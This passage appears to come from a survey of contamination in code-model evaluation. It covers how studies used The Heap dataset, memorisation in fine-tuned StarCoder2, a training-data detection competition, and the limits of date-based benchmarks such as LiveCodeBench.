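*Analyzing the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on the Code Completion Performance* (Witte, 2025) has the same weakness. The thesis treats The Heap as unseen by the models, but it starts from all 5,168,193 Java files, the number before filtering, and its method section doesn't mention the labels either. If these files overlap with The Stack v2 as much as StackLessV2 did, more than half of them have a copy there. The subtitle of the paper on The Heap may encourage this mistake by calling the dataset "contamination-free", which is true at best after the user has filtered it.

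Witte found that comments such as "TODO: fix this" had almost no effect on how well models completed the surrounding code. A third thesis, Buzatu's *Data hound* (2025), found slightly higher scores on code containing languages other than English. Both studies compare groups of files within The Heap, so leftover copies would distort the results mainly if one group had more of them than the other.

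Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) used The Heap for training instead of testing in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* They fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 of its Java files to see what the model would memorise, so they needed files it had not seen before. They also tested its memory of frequently copied passages from its original training data. The largest version could reproduce 54.9% of them before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. This drop fits the explanation Hernández López and colleagues gave for their smaller gaps under full fine-tuning.

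A 2026 competition used The Heap to test methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a given file. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the organisers took seen files from a subset of The Stack v2 and unseen files from The Heap, the latter chosen using the near-duplicate labels. The organisers warn that the two sets may differ in other ways, such as dates and choice of words. For instance, a detector could do well by recognising GPL notices instead of signs that the model trained on a file. An evaluation that compares the filtered files with the rest has a similar problem, because widely copied files may be easier to predict even if the model has not trained on them.

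### Using only newer problems

Another way to avoid overlap is to test a model only on problems published after its developers finished collecting training data. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, recording when each one appeared. An evaluator needs to know only the model's cutoff date, so the method also works for closed models. The problems come with tests, so any correct solution counts, however the model writes it.

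According to Popescu, LiveCodeBench results suggest that some models' scores on older benchmarks were inflated. For example, the smaller instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder had done better than Gemini Pro and Claude 2 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, possibly because of contamination.

Date-based test sets go out of date faster than The Heap. Suppose a benchmark has 600 problems, published over a year at 50 a month. A model with a training cutoff halfway through the year can be tested on 300 of them, and a model with a cutoff at the end of the year can't be tested on any. The organisers have to keep adding problems, and if the new ones are harder, a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones. A new contest problem may also need the same algorithm as an old one.

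Dates are less reliable for ordinary source code, because a new repository may contain old library code that the model was trained on. An evaluator who wants recent project code should therefore choose files written after the cutoff, then compare them with the public corpora to catch any older code.
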